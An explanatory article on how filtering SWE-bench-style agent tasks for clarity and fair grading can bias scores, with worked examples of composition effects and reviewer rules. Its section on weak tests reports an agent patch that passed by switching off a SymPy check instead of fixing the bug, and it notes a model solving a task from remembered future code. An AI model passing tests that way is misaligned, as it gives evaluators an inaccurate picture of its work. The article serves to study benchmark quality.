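# Selection bias when agent tasks are filtered for clarity and fair grading

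## Agent tasks and why some are filtered out

Selection bias is the error that enters a measurement when some members of a population are more likely than others to be sampled. It can affect benchmarks for AI agents, which are language models that work through a job over many steps, reading files, running commands and correcting their mistakes. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers compare agents. Each task has an instruction, a working environment, and a grader that decides whether the agent passed. Benchmark builders discard many tasks because the instructions are too vague to follow or the graders fail correct work. The remaining tasks measure performance more reliably, but the filtering may have removed a disproportionate share of hard tasks, or of the tasks closest to ordinary work. If so, a high score is weaker evidence of ability than it appears.

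Most of the evidence comes from programming, much of it from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) and its descendants. *SWE-bench* built its tasks from the public records of software projects, and nearly all the later problems with those tasks arose because the records were created for a different purpose.

### From bug report to graded task

Open-source developers do much of their work in public on GitHub. A user who finds a bug or wants a new feature opens an issue, a short post about the problem. Someone then submits a fix as a pull request, a set of code changes that the project's maintainers review and, if satisfied, merge. Careful contributors include tests, small programs that run the code and check that it behaves properly.

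These records already contain what is needed for an agent task. The issue becomes the instruction. The repository, which holds all the project's code, becomes the environment after the builders restore it to its state before the fix. The tests that came with the fix become the grader.

Jimenez and colleagues started from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python repositories. They kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's test files. Then they ran each candidate's tests with and without the human fix and required at least one test to go from failing to passing, since otherwise the tests could not distinguish a solved issue from an unsolved one. They also dropped candidates that would not install or run, which left 2,294 tasks.

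The agent receives the issue text, which averages 195 words, and a codebase, which averages 438,000 lines. It never sees the tests. The benchmark's software then applies the agent's changes (its patch) and runs two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests check that the problem is fixed. The pass-to-pass tests, which the code already passed before the fix, check that the agent hasn't broken anything else. A single failure in either group fails the task, and the benchmark score is the percentage of tasks passed.

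OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents a task from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra, as a good example. A user reported that `kernS`, a function that turns text into a mathematical expression, crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`, and included the few lines of code that caused the crash. The hidden test runs `kernS` on the same input and checks that it returns the right expression, however the programmer repaired the function. The reviewer comments that OpenAI published contain no criticism of the issue or the test. The task is sound because a competent solver can complete it from the information given and the grader accepts correct work.

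Task 14520, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, went through the same pipeline but was useless as a test. A user reported that a text-processing tool, `TfidfVectorizer`, accepted a setting called `copy` but ignored it, and asked whether they had missed something. A reasonable programmer might make the tool obey the setting, but the maintainers decided to retire it. The hidden test checks that using `copy` triggers a deprecation warning, a notice that a feature will be removed. The warning must match a specific two-sentence text, including version numbers. The issue contains neither the decision nor the wording, which the developers settled in a pull request discussion that the agent cannot read, so OpenAI considered the task nearly impossible.

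A task is broken if a fault in its instruction, environment or grader makes the result a poor measure of the agent. An agent that fails scikit-learn-14520 may have written a good fix, and a pass would also be suspicious. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a similar task from the web framework Django, where the tests require a parameter named `edit_only` that the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 supplied it, and its written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later Django release.

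OpenAI used SWE-bench to help judge how far its models could act autonomously, as part of its framework for catastrophic risks. Many impossible tasks would make a model look less capable than it was, so OpenAI had software developers review the tasks and, with the benchmark's creators, released a cleaned set of 500, SWE-bench Verified. Problems remained, and in February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation the same year, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of Pro's public tasks were broken too.

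### How tasks break

An instruction is underspecified when it leaves out something the grader requires and the solver cannot reasonably infer. For example, SymPy task 18199 comes from a pull request that dealt with three separate issues about one function. The agent gets the text of only one issue, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the issue they were given and failed on the other two.

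Under that definition, whether an issue is underspecified depends on what a developer can "reasonably infer". Nearly every real bug report has gaps, and a competent developer fills most of them by looking at how the surrounding code handles similar cases. In its audit of Pro, OpenAI gave its reviewing agents access to the repositories so that they could distinguish ambiguity that nearby code resolves from information that is missing. Two reviewers who know a codebase unequally well can therefore disagree about whether an issue is underspecified, even if both read it carefully.

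An overly strict test rejects some correct solutions because it checks for details nobody stated. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) imagine giving only the specification to several capable programmers who know the repository, and ask whether the tests would accept every correct solution, even if each programmer solved the problem differently. One of their examples is a Django date widget that crashed on absurdly large years. The issue was a request to stop the crash, but the test passes only if the widget returns exactly the string `0-0-0`. A developer could stop the crash by returning the values the user submitted, as the widget already does with other invalid dates, but this solution would fail the test.

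Names cause the same problem. The tests for a task from pylint, a code-checking tool, import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the original developer made up and the issue never mentions. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) calls what the agent must do in such cases guesswork. Jimenez and colleagues set out to exclude tasks whose tests call functions or classes that the fix introduced, because even a human might find such tasks impossible, but the pylint task got through.

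Underspecified instructions and overly strict tests are often the same fault, a mismatch between the instructions and the test. The scikit-learn task could be made fair either by adding the warning text to the issue or by loosening the test. Reviewers who agree that a task is broken may therefore label it differently.

A weak test makes the opposite error and accepts wrong or incomplete solutions. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, give an example from SymPy. In one mode of the library, creating a point with ordinary coordinates raised an error about imaginary ones. The developers corrected the faulty check. An agent's patch instead turned the check off in that mode, and it passed the tests even though it allows points with imaginary coordinates. *SWE-ABS* (2026), a method for strengthening such tests, assumes that every correct patch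 passes the developers' tests and that some incorrect patches do too. The scikit-learn task shows that the first assumption doesn't always hold, since a correct patch can fail the tests.

Aggarwal and Hu point out that strict tests lower scores and weak tests raise them. A clarity filter is a rule by which people or models remove tasks they judge underspecified or unfairly graded. Because it mainly targets unfair failures, it can remove much of the downward error and leave the upward error unchanged. The SymPy patch that silenced the check passed in SWE-bench Verified, even though human reviewers had already reviewed that set.

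### What a score is supposed to describe

Reliability is the degree to which scores reflect stable differences between agents rather than error in the tasks or the grading. For tests of people, the California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* defines it as consistency when examiners repeat the procedure. Suppose two agents write equally good code for the pylint task, but only one happens to name its helper function `get_annotation`. That agent passes and the other fails, and a second run could reverse the result, so tasks like this add noise to the scores. A task that no agent can pass instead lowers every agent's score by the same amount, which doesn't change their ranking.

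Ecological validity is the degree to which test results hold for the real work and conditions the test represents. An agent that fixes nine out of ten clearly described bugs might do far worse when a customer writes only that the export "looks wrong". The term comes from psychology. In *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) complain that researchers use it to dismiss experiments without saying which real-world context they mean, and recommend naming the context. They trace the idea to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who wanted experimenters to state the conditions they meant to generalise to and then sample tasks from those conditions. According to *Keep it real*, Brunswik thought psychologists applied a double standard, because they sampled subjects in order to generalise to a population but generally did not sample tasks that way.

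A benchmark's target population is the body of real work that its score is meant to describe. For SWE-bench, this might be every issue the maintainers of its 12 repositories ever resolved, bug fixing in Python, or software engineering as a whole. One set of tasks can represent the narrowest of these well and the broadest badly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 17.1% used random sampling from a defined space of tasks, while 46.2% at least partly picked items from a larger set by rule, which is also how a clarity filter works.

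### When a filter becomes biased

No reviewer can see soundness directly. Reviewers read the issue, the tests and perhaps the original fix, and then they judge, so they will sometimes discard a sound task. That is a false removal. False removals cost tasks, but they need not cause bias: if reviewers wrongly threw out one sound task in five purely at random, the set would shrink and, chance aside, keep its character. The filter is biased with respect to difficulty when

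P(removed | sound and hard) ≠ P(removed | sound and easy),

that is, when the chance of losing a sound task depends on how hard it is. The worry is that the left side is larger. The same condition covers realism, with "messy, as real requests tend to be" in place of "hard" and "tidy" in place of "easy".

There are reasons to expect such a dependence. A reviewer new to a codebase can easily mistake a hard task for an unclear one, because details an expert would infer seem to be missing. OpenAI's reviewers had time to study each repository but did not necessarily know it beforehand, and any one of the three who read a task could remove it by objecting. OpenAI called the process "likely to be overzealous". On realism, Brand and Denain (2025) argue in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that the review also removed loosely scoped issues that an agent might have solved with more context,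 and that the benchmark now covers "a somewhat biased subset of real-world coding". *REAP* (2026), a system that turns developers' real requests to a coding assistant into benchmark tasks, drops prompts that tests cannot reliably evaluate, though there may be nothing wrong with them as work requests.

Filtering could bias the set of tasks even if reviewers never made a mistake. A task can be broken even though the work behind it was real. The scikit-learn maintainers did have to decide what to do about `copy`, and they decided by discussing it. Discarding the task is right because its result means nothing, but doing so also removes from the sample a piece of work that people settled in conversation. If large or open-ended jobs break more often when someone turns them into tasks, a flawless filter will under-represent them. The early rule against newly created names probably has this kind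 of effect. New features need new names more often than bug fixes do, so the rule likely removes a larger share of features, even if each removal is fair.

Filtering does not necessarily bias the sample. *RealSWE* (2026) began with 1,229 tasks from Verified and Pro and kept 381, almost entirely by requiring each task to contain every category of information on a list. The kept tasks were no easier than the 848 excluded ones, had no smaller patches, and were no more concentrated in a few repositories. However, this comparison is limited because the Verified tasks in the pool had already been filtered once.

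Complaints about filtered benchmarks tend to combine three claims that need different evidence. One is that the kept tasks are easier than the pool they came from. Testing this requires a measure of difficulty that does not depend on the suspect graders, such as an estimate of how long a developer would need. A higher pass rate is not enough evidence, because removing impossible tasks raises the pass rate even if every remaining task is as hard as before.

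The claim that a filtered set is less like real work is separate from the claim that it is easier, and testing it means comparing the set with the target population. One claim can be true when the other is false. If the target population is routine maintenance made up mostly of quick fixes, losing some day-long tasks could bring a benchmark closer to it. The *RealSWE* selection was no easier than its pool, but every task in it came with complete information, and Brand and Denain note that engineers often work from vaguer requests.

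Whether the scores mislead depends on what a reader concludes from them. Brand and Denain consider Verified biased and most of its tasks small, but they still hold that near-perfect scores would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium issues in Python repositories on their own. That conclusion is reasonable, but the scores don't measure the share of a software engineer's job that a model can do. A ranking of agents can also stay the same after a change in the tasks that makes the percentages useless as a description of real work. Unfiltered scores can mislead too, because broken tasks can make a capable model look weak in the safety assessment that prompted OpenAI to clean the set.

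## How a filter changes a score

A clarity filter can raise an agent's score by removing failures that were not the agent's fault. It can also raise the score by changing the difficulty mix, the shares of easy, medium and hard tasks in the set. The part of a score change due to a changed mix is called the composition effect. The term comes from economics. *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (2017) explains that economists split the wage gap between two groups into a part due to the groups' different characteristics and a part that those differences leave unexplained.

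### A model of the score

Suppose the builders of a benchmark sort its tasks into difficulty bands, for example by how long a developer would need. Four numbers describe each band:

- w is the band's share of all tasks.
- b is the share of the band's tasks that are broken.
- p is the share of the band's sound tasks that the agent solves.
- k is the share of the band's sound tasks that the filter keeps.

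Assume for now that agents never solve broken tasks and that the filter catches all of them. In each band a fraction 1 − b of the tasks is sound, and the agent solves a fraction p of those. Adding up over the bands gives

raw score = Σ w(1 − b)p.

After filtering, each band contributes w(1 − b)k to the tasks that remain, so

filtered score = Σ w(1 − b)kp / Σ w(1 − b)k.

The denominator is the fraction of the original set that survives. A useful reference point is Σ wp, the score the agent would get if someone repaired every broken task and discarded nothing. This assumes that a repaired task is as hard as the sound tasks in its band. If (1 − b)k is the same in every band, the filtered score equals Σ wp. Otherwise the filter has changed the proportion of tasks in each band.

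### A worked example

In this invented example, a benchmark has 600 short tasks, of which 20% are broken, and 400 long tasks, of which 50% are broken. An agent solves 60% of the sound short tasks (288 of 480), 20% of the sound long tasks (40 of 200), and none of the broken tasks, for a total of 328 out of 1,000.

| Version of the set | Short tasks | Long tasks | Long share | Solved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
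| As built | 600 | 400 | 40.0% | 328 | 32.8% |
| Every broken task repaired | 600 | 400 | 40.0% | 440 | 44.0% |
| Exactly the broken tasks removed | 480 | 200 | 29.4% | 328 | 48.2% |
| 25% of sound short and 50% of sound long tasks also removed | 360 | 100 | 21.7% | 236 | 51.3% |

Repairing the broken tasks adds 11.2 points. The mix stays the same, so the whole gain comes from ending unfair failures.

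Removing the broken tasks instead of repairing them raises the score by another 4.2 points, even when reviewers make no mistakes. Long tasks were broken more often, so the filter removes half of them but only a fifth of the short ones. False removals add another 3.1 points because they also affect long tasks more. The agent is no better at long or short tasks in the last row than in the first.

Of the 18.5-point rise, 11.2 points come from correcting an error and 7.3 from a composition effect. With two bands, the composition effect is the fall in the share of long tasks multiplied by the gap between the two solve rates, here 18.3 points times 0.4. It is zero if the agent solves both kinds of task equally often.

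The split depends slightly on the order of the steps. If the mix changes first, while the broken tasks still lower the solve rates to 48% and 10%, the composition effect is 6.9 points. The missing 0.4 points come from the two changes acting together. Kitagawa decomposition, which *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) applies to changes in the job market, reports this remainder separately as an interaction. It is negligible here, but the choice of baseline can matter more. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) warns that, in a related method, choosing a different reference group can reverse the conclusion.

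Removing tasks that no agent can pass divides every score by 0.68, which leaves the ranking of agents unchanged even if that ranking was already wrong. Suppose a second agent solves 50% of sound short tasks and 40% of sound long ones. If every task were repaired, it would lead the first agent by 46.0% to 44.0%. But it trails by 32.0% to 32.8% on the set as built, and by 47.1% to 48.2% after error-free filtering.

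The raw score underweighted long tasks even before filtering, because an agent that is good at long tasks gets no credit for a broken one that nobody can pass. The filter makes this loss visible in the task counts. Uneven false removals add to the underweighting, and in the last row of the table the second agent trails the first, 47.8% to 51.3%.

### Broken tasks that agents solve anyway

Real agents solve some broken tasks by guesswork or from memory. Aggarwal and Hu had two language models judge whether the tests in SWE-bench Verified would reject a reasonable correct fix, and both models flagged 117 of the 500 tasks. The 30 best entries on the public leaderboard still solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average, compared with 88% of the rest.

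If an agent solves broken tasks at rate q, each band's raw rate rises by bq. If the agent in the example solved broken tasks half as often as sound ones, its raw score would be 38.4% instead of 32.8%, and repair would add only 5.6 points. The later steps would not change, since they concern only sound tasks.

Aggarwal and Hu's results also show how the model behaves with real numbers. They used OpenAI's estimates of how long a developer would need for each task.

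| Estimated time | Tasks | Flagged | Solve rate, flagged | Solve rate, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 13% | 41% | 93% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 25% | 32% | 85% |
| Over 1 hour | 45 | 58% | 16% | 68% |

If a filter discarded every flagged task, the average score of the 30 entries would rise from about 74% to 88%, and the share of tasks over an hour would fall from 9% to 5%. Repairing the flagged tasks instead would bring the score to almost 87%, if repaired tasks were as hard as unflagged ones in the same band. The composition effect would therefore be only about one point, because there were few long tasks and strong agents solve most of the unflagged ones. But the filter would remove over half of the tasks over an hour, leaving only 19, and each would count for more than five points of the score on long tasks.

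Pass rates alone don't determine b and p. If an agent passes 10% of the long tasks, half of them may be broken and the agent may solve 20% of the rest, or none may be broken and the agent may solve 10%. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) examined 125 command-line tasks that no agent had passed honestly. After checks on the reference solutions, the computing environment and the graders, 78 remained as candidates for real difficulty. The other 47 had the same pass rate of zero, but they had a fault or lacked evidence that anyone could solve them.

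### The mix can shift the other way

The formulas don't require long tasks to be flawed more often than short ones. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) collected tasks whose quality all the human reviewers agreed on. Among the Python tasks from SWE-bench, the developers' own fix averaged 74 lines when the issue was underspecified and 26 when it was clear. In *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), a similar benchmark for seven other programming languages, the fix averaged 98 lines for underspecified issues and 140 for clear ones. Removing the underspecified tasks would therefore shift the Python set towards small fixes and the other set slightly towards large ones. Patch size is only a rough guide to difficulty, and both comparisons leave out tasks that reviewers disagreed on.

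The filter in *RealSWE*, which kept only tasks with complete information, made the set harder. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 53.9% of the tasks the filter kept and 63.0% of those it excluded. This is partly because the filter kept a larger share of feature requests, which all seven models tested solved less often than bug fixes. A bug report had to contain five kinds of information and a feature request only three, so the filter kept 23% of the bug fixes and 49% of the feature requests.

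### Why comparing scores within bands can miss the bias

If a filter only changed the mix of tasks across bands, the score within each band should stay the same, so a rise within bands suggests that the filter removed broken tasks. OpenAI reasoned this way about Verified, where scores rose within difficulty categories. In the example, the error-free filter raises the score from 48% to 60% on short tasks and from 10% to 20% on long ones.

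But one long task may take just over an hour and another a whole day, and a filter that discards the harder sound tasks within a band also raises the band's score. Suppose the 100 long tasks that survive in the last row of the example are the easier ones, and the agent solves 30% of them. It would then have solved only 10% of the 100 sound long tasks that the filter discarded. The score on long tasks would rise from 10% to 30%, and someone comparing bands might credit the whole rise to the removal of broken tasks, when half of it came from discarding harder sound tasks.

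Restoring the original mix by reweighting doesn't solve this. Giving short tasks a weight of 60% and long tasks a weight of 40% produces

0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 30% = 48%,

while the repaired score is 44%. The weights restore the influence of long tasks as a group, but the long tasks that remain are still too easy. Narrower bands would help, if the time estimates were accurate enough to support them and each band still had enough tasks.

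This problem may appear in Aggarwal and Hu's data. They had a model loosen the flagged tests and then regraded patches that had failed. If every patch that newly passed counted as correct, the 30 leaderboard entries would solve about 69% of the flagged tasks on average. They would have solved about 83% if they had done as well as on unflagged tasks with the same time estimates. The gap is only suggestive, because the flagged tasks may be harder in ways the estimates miss, and some tests may still be too strict, since the model declined to loosen the tests for 15 tasks.

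The bias is certain when builders select tasks by whether agents solve them. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing automated judges of agents' work, drew on data-analysis tasks, some underspecified. Its builders ran two models on each task and discarded every task where fewer than half the attempts succeeded. They acknowledge that this "biases tasks to an easier subset" and accept it because they were studying the judges, not the agents. Dividing the tasks into bands cannot remove this bias, because a task's chance of being kept depends directly on how often agents solve it.

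### Why false removals may rise with difficulty

The example uses assumed discard rates of 25% for sound short tasks and 50% for sound long ones. A filter plausibly discards a larger share of sound long tasks, but this is a conjecture.

Reviewers probably reject longer tasks by mistake more often, partly because these tasks have more requirements to state. Suppose a reviewer has a 3% chance of wrongly deciding that any given requirement is missing from the instruction. The chance of at least one mistake is about 6% for a task with two requirements and 26% for a task with ten. Longer tasks probably also have more valid solutions. A reviewer may judge the tests unfair after thinking of just one solution they would reject, without noticing that it would break something elsewhere in the program.

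Tasks are also harder to judge when reviewers are new to the code, and there is some indirect evidence for this. *SPICE*, by Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, describes how seven software engineering researchers labelled 840 tasks by OpenAI's criteria. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Agreement about the tests was relatively high in the first week, when many tasks came from a project the team had already discussed in depth. It fell to about zero in a week that included an unfamiliar project, even though the reviewers spent up to two hours getting to know each new one. OpenAI's own reviewers reached only 0.24 on the clarity of issues and 0.41 on the tests. These figures show that the judgments are noisy, particularly in unfamiliar code, but not that the errors are mostly false objections or that they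 become more common as tasks get harder.

The filter could also have the opposite effect and keep hard tasks too often, including some broken ones. Someone who opens a large job may write a longer and more careful description, and a tired reviewer may approve a complicated test after finding nothing obviously wrong.

Published error rates don't show whether filters wrongly discard hard tasks more often than easy ones, because they mostly describe easy tasks or averages. Aggarwal and Hu's two judges wrongly flagged only 4% of tasks known to be fine, but these were all tasks that at least 90% of the top 30 entries had solved, so the 4% is weak evidence about sound tasks that are hard. The automated filter in *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* wrongly discards between 0.7% and 6.6% of clear tasks and between 6.4% and 30.1% of adequately tested ones, depending on the model and the programming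 languages, but the paper doesn't break these rates down by difficulty. It argues that such mistakes reduce the quantity of data without letting bad tasks in. That is a reasonable defence for training data, the paper's main application, but it holds for a benchmark only if the losses are spread evenly.

### When one objection is enough

Builders usually ask several people to review each task, so they need a rule for combining the reviews. Verified uses the strictest common rule, which discards a task if any one of three reviewers objects. OpenAI chose it because reviewers easily miss faults.

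Let e be the chance that a reviewer wrongly objects to a sound task. The task survives only if all three reviewers avoid the mistake. If they err independently, this happens with probability (1 − e)³, so

chance of false removal = 1 − (1 − e)³.

If three reviewers each wrongly object to 10% of tasks, independently of one another, the chance that at least one wrongly objects to a given task is 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%. At 20% each, it is 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8%. These rates are close to the 25% and 50% in the worked example, so fairly ordinary reviewers could produce losses of that size.

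Other rules wrongly remove fewer tasks but miss more faults. The last column below assumes each reviewer notices a real fault 70% of the time.

| A task goes if | False removals at e = 10% | False removals at e = 20% | Broken tasks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| any of three objects | 27.1% | 48.8% | 97.3% |
| at least two object | 2.8% | 10.4% | 78.4% |
| all three object | 0.1% | 0.8% | 34.3% |

The any-of-three rule also magnifies differences between bands. If reviewers wrongly object to 10% of short tasks and 20% of long ones, a single reviewer keeps 90% of the sound short tasks and 80% of the sound long ones, while three reviewers keep 73% and 51%. More reviewers would catch more flawed tasks but would also skew the remaining set further toward short tasks.

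Reviewers rarely err independently, though, because they read the same issue and can be confused by the same unfamiliar convention. If all three always made the same mistakes, a 10% error rate would stay at 10% under every rule. When errors only tend to coincide, the error rate for the any-of-three rule lies between 10% and 27.1%. One of Aggarwal and Hu's two model judges wrongly flagged 17 of 94 sound tasks, and the other wrongly flagged 4, all of which were among the 17. Discarding a task when either model objected would have removed 18% of the sound tasks, compared with about 22% if their errors had been independent. Requiring both to object would have removed 4%, compared with less than 1% if the errors had been independent.

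The choice of rule makes a large difference for SWE-bench. Of its tasks, 38.3% were judged underspecified by at least one of OpenAI's three reviewers. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* kept only unanimous verdicts and found 61 underspecified tasks out of 1,699, or less than 4%. Neither figure is the true share of broken tasks, because the first includes every false objection and the second omits every fault that even one reviewer missed. The effect can be smaller elsewhere. *VABench* (2026), a test of spatial skills in AI systems, had three people label the systems' behaviour and recomputed the results under all three rules. The same three systems came out on top each time, although the leader on one criterion changed.

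Reviewers can also discuss their disagreements instead of voting. *Multi-SWE-bench* had two reviewers label each task separately and then agree on a final label, and it kept 1,632 of 2,456 tasks. In its later audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI had five engineers review each flagged task and sent disagreements for further investigation. Discussion lets a reviewer who knows the code explain why an apparent gap is not a real one, which could save sound tasks that the any-of-three rule would discard.

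## SWE-bench before and after human filtering

OpenAI's human review of SWE-bench is the best-documented case of filtering for clarity, because OpenAI released its reviewers' judgments on both the tasks it kept and those it discarded. The released data imply that tasks estimated to take over an hour were about a third as likely to pass the review as shorter ones. It is much harder to work out how many of the discarded long tasks were sound.

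### How the reviewers judged a task

OpenAI had 93 experienced Python developers review 1,699 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench. Its engineers first labelled 50 tasks carefully and used them to test applicants, accepting only those who passed. Three developers reviewed each task separately. Oliva and colleagues estimate that the work took about 2,265 hours, or 27 minutes per review.

OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* told reviewers to imagine an experienced engineer who has the issue text and the codebase but cannot ask for clarification. Reviewers saw the developers' fix and the hidden tests, and gave the issue and the tests separate scores from 0 to 3.

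| Score | Issue text | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clear what a solution requires | Accept all possible solutions |
| 1 | Some gaps, but one sensible reading | Accept most correct solutions, may miss unusual ones |
| 2 | Vague, unclear what would count as success | May miss perfectly reasonable solutions |
| 3 | Almost impossible to understand without more information | Too narrow, too broad, or about something else |

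OpenAI treated a score of 2 or 3 as severe and used the highest of the three reviewers' scores, so it discarded a task if any reviewer gave a 2 or 3. It also discarded a task if any reviewer reported another major problem. Reviewers rated their confidence from 1 to 5, but OpenAI did not use these ratings in filtering, so an objection counted equally however confident the reviewer was.

Whether a task was kept therefore depended on the cutoff between scores of 1 and 2. For the tests, a 1 meant that they might reject "unusual" correct solutions, and a 2 meant that they might reject "reasonable" ones. Two reviewers could agree on exactly which solutions the tests would reject and still disagree on whether to give a 1 or a 2.

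### What they objected to

At least one reviewer gave the tests a severe score in 61.1% of tasks, and the issue text in 38.3%. Filtering out tasks with these or other major problems removed 68.3% of the sample, or about 1,160 tasks, and left about 539.

Nearly nine in ten of the removed tasks had a severe score for their tests. The review removed at most 7.2% of the sample, about 122 tasks, solely because of an unclear issue or some other problem. It therefore selected much more heavily for tests that accept different solutions than for clearly written issues.

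Many of the removals rested on split verdicts. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* reports that all three reviewers faulted the tests of 321 tasks and the issue text of 61. These tasks account for at most 382 of the 1,160 removals. For each of the others, about two-thirds of everything removed, at least one reviewer accepted the issue text and at least one accepted the tests. Some of these tasks may still be broken, but the number of split verdicts fits OpenAI's view that the filtering was probably overzealous.

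Unanimous approval did not guarantee a sound task either. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* reports that two of its authors reread the unanimous verdicts and dropped 34 tasks from their set on issue clarity and 148 from their set on tests. The totals indicate that the three reviewers had approved practically all of these. The main reasons were issues that put essential information behind a link and tests that require an exact error message the issue never gives. The 148 are about 22% of the tasks whose tests all three reviewers had accepted.

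Some of these corrections are debatable, including both examples the paper illustrates. One is a request to the plotting library matplotlib that refers to code visible only in a linked image. The paper counts this as missing information, but OpenAI had told its reviewers to assume that images embedded in an issue would be visible. The other concerns Django's command-line tool, which printed a raw stack trace when a user made a mistake in a subcommand. The test requires a full error line ending in `invalid int value: 'twelve'`, which the issue doesn't contain. However, Python's standard argument parser writes that line automatically. A programmer who restored the normal error messages would probably pass without knowing the wording, so the three reviewers who approved the test may have been right.

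### How many long tasks survived

Reviewers also estimated how long an experienced engineer who had spent a few hours with the codebase would take to understand the problem and write a solution. *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024), which introduced a related benchmark of visual JavaScript tasks, tabulates these estimates for the whole sample, for Verified, and for SWE-bench Lite, an earlier subset of 300 tasks, 231 of which had estimates. The last column below is calculated from those percentages and OpenAI's removal rate.

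| Estimated time | All 1,699 reviewed | Lite | Verified | Share that passed the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 24.5% | 37.7% | 38.8% | about 51% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 53.3% | 56.3% | 52.2% | about 31% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 19.4% | 6.1% | 8.4% | about 13% |
| Over 4 hours | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.6% | about 6% |

In the original sample, 77.8% of tasks were estimated to take under an hour, compared with 91% in Verified. The number of tasks estimated to take over an hour fell from about 377 to 45.

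These 45 are probably all the long tasks that passed. OpenAI included as many tasks over an hour as it could and then filled the remaining places at random, and with 500 places available it had no reason to leave any long task out. The other 494 or so survivors must have been shorter tasks. The survival rates are therefore

- long tasks: 45 / 377 = 12%
- shorter tasks: 494 / 1,322 = 37%.

OpenAI did not publish these rates. They depend on the assumptions that OpenAI kept every surviving long task and that the difficulty estimates were combined in the same way for both sets. *SWE-smith* (2025), a project that generates training tasks for coding agents, gives almost the same distribution for the full sample, using the majority estimate for each task, or the median if there was no majority. OpenAI counted 196 tasks under 15 minutes in Verified, while the tabulation has 194, a difference too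 small to matter here.

The rates for the two shorter bands also assume that the random draw for Verified evenly left out the roughly 39 short tasks that passed the review but were not included. Depending on how those tasks were split between the bands, the survival rate could be anywhere from 47% to 56% for tasks under 15 minutes and from 29% to 33% for tasks of 15 minutes to an hour. Under any split, the survival rate falls from each band to the next longer one.

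Favouring long tasks in the final selection raised their share only slightly, from 8.3% of the tasks that survived filtering to 9.0% of the benchmark. To restore the original 22.2% without repairing any tasks, OpenAI would have had to shrink the benchmark to about 203 tasks, 45 long and 158 short.

*SWE-smith* uses a language model to predict the time band of all 2,294 SWE-bench tasks from their issue text and fixes, including the roughly 600 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers never saw. The model estimated that 19.4% of the full set and 8.6% of Verified would take over an hour. These results suggest that the reviewed sample was typical of the whole benchmark, but they cannot confirm that the reviewers' time estimates are accurate, because the model was trained on those estimates.

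### Whether the missing long tasks were broken

A 12% survival rate for long tasks doesn't show how many sound tasks the reviewers removed. About 12% would survive if 84% of long tasks were broken and reviewers kept 73% of the sound ones, but also if 60% were broken and reviewers kept only 30% of the sound ones. In the first case most removals would be justified, while in the second the review would have removed 70% of the sound long tasks.

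Long tasks probably were flawed more often. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* reports that when all three reviewers faulted the tests, the developers' fix averaged 78 lines across 2.2 files. When all three approved them, it averaged 14 lines across 1.2 files. A larger fix usually introduces more names, messages and design choices that a test can depend on without the issue mentioning them. Aggarwal and Hu's model judges also flagged 58% of the long tasks that remained in Verified, a much higher share than for short tasks. This suggests that the reviewers were not especially harsh on long tasks, unless the models, like people, tend to find fault with anything complicated.

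Some of the survival gap could be an artefact of how people estimate time. Three annotators who applied OpenAI's time bands to 100 tasks for *SWE-bench Multimodal* said that detailed descriptions and reproduction code had inclined them towards shorter estimates. If OpenAI's reviewers reacted the same way, they would have given vague issues longer estimates and also been more likely to fail them. Vagueness would then make long tasks appear to fail more often than they really did.

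OpenAI's instructions partly guarded against this. If an issue was too ambiguous to solve, the reviewer could estimate the time as if someone had clarified what was wanted but the engineer still had to work out how to do it. The size of the fix is another check because it doesn't depend on how well the issue was written, and it shows the same pattern as the time estimates. It is imperfect, because a few very large fixes can dominate an average. One visual task in *SWE-bench Multimodal* had a 163-line fix but still fell in the shortest time band, because most of the change was to an automatically generated file.

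Few people have timed engineers on these tasks, but the evaluation group METR did so on six tasks from Verified for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). According to Brand and Denain, the four tasks estimated at under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The two estimated at one to four hours took between two and three hours, within the estimated range. Six tasks are too few to correct the whole distribution, and the engineers' familiarity with the code is unknown. Still, two of the four supposedly quick fixes took over an hour, so the true share of tasks that take under an hour may be well below the reviewers' estimate of 91%.

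If reviewers misjudged task times at random, some tasks would be in the wrong time band, and the bands' survival rates would look too similar. The true gap between short and long tasks would then be wider than the measured 37% against 12%. Vagueness has the opposite effect on the measured gap, and nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which is larger.

### OpenAI's case for the filtered set

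OpenAI acknowledged that Verified leans towards easier tasks, but argued that the scores became more accurate at any given level of difficulty. As evidence, it cited GPT-4o's scores of 16% on SWE-bench and 33.2% on Verified, both using Agentless, an open-source program for coding with a language model.

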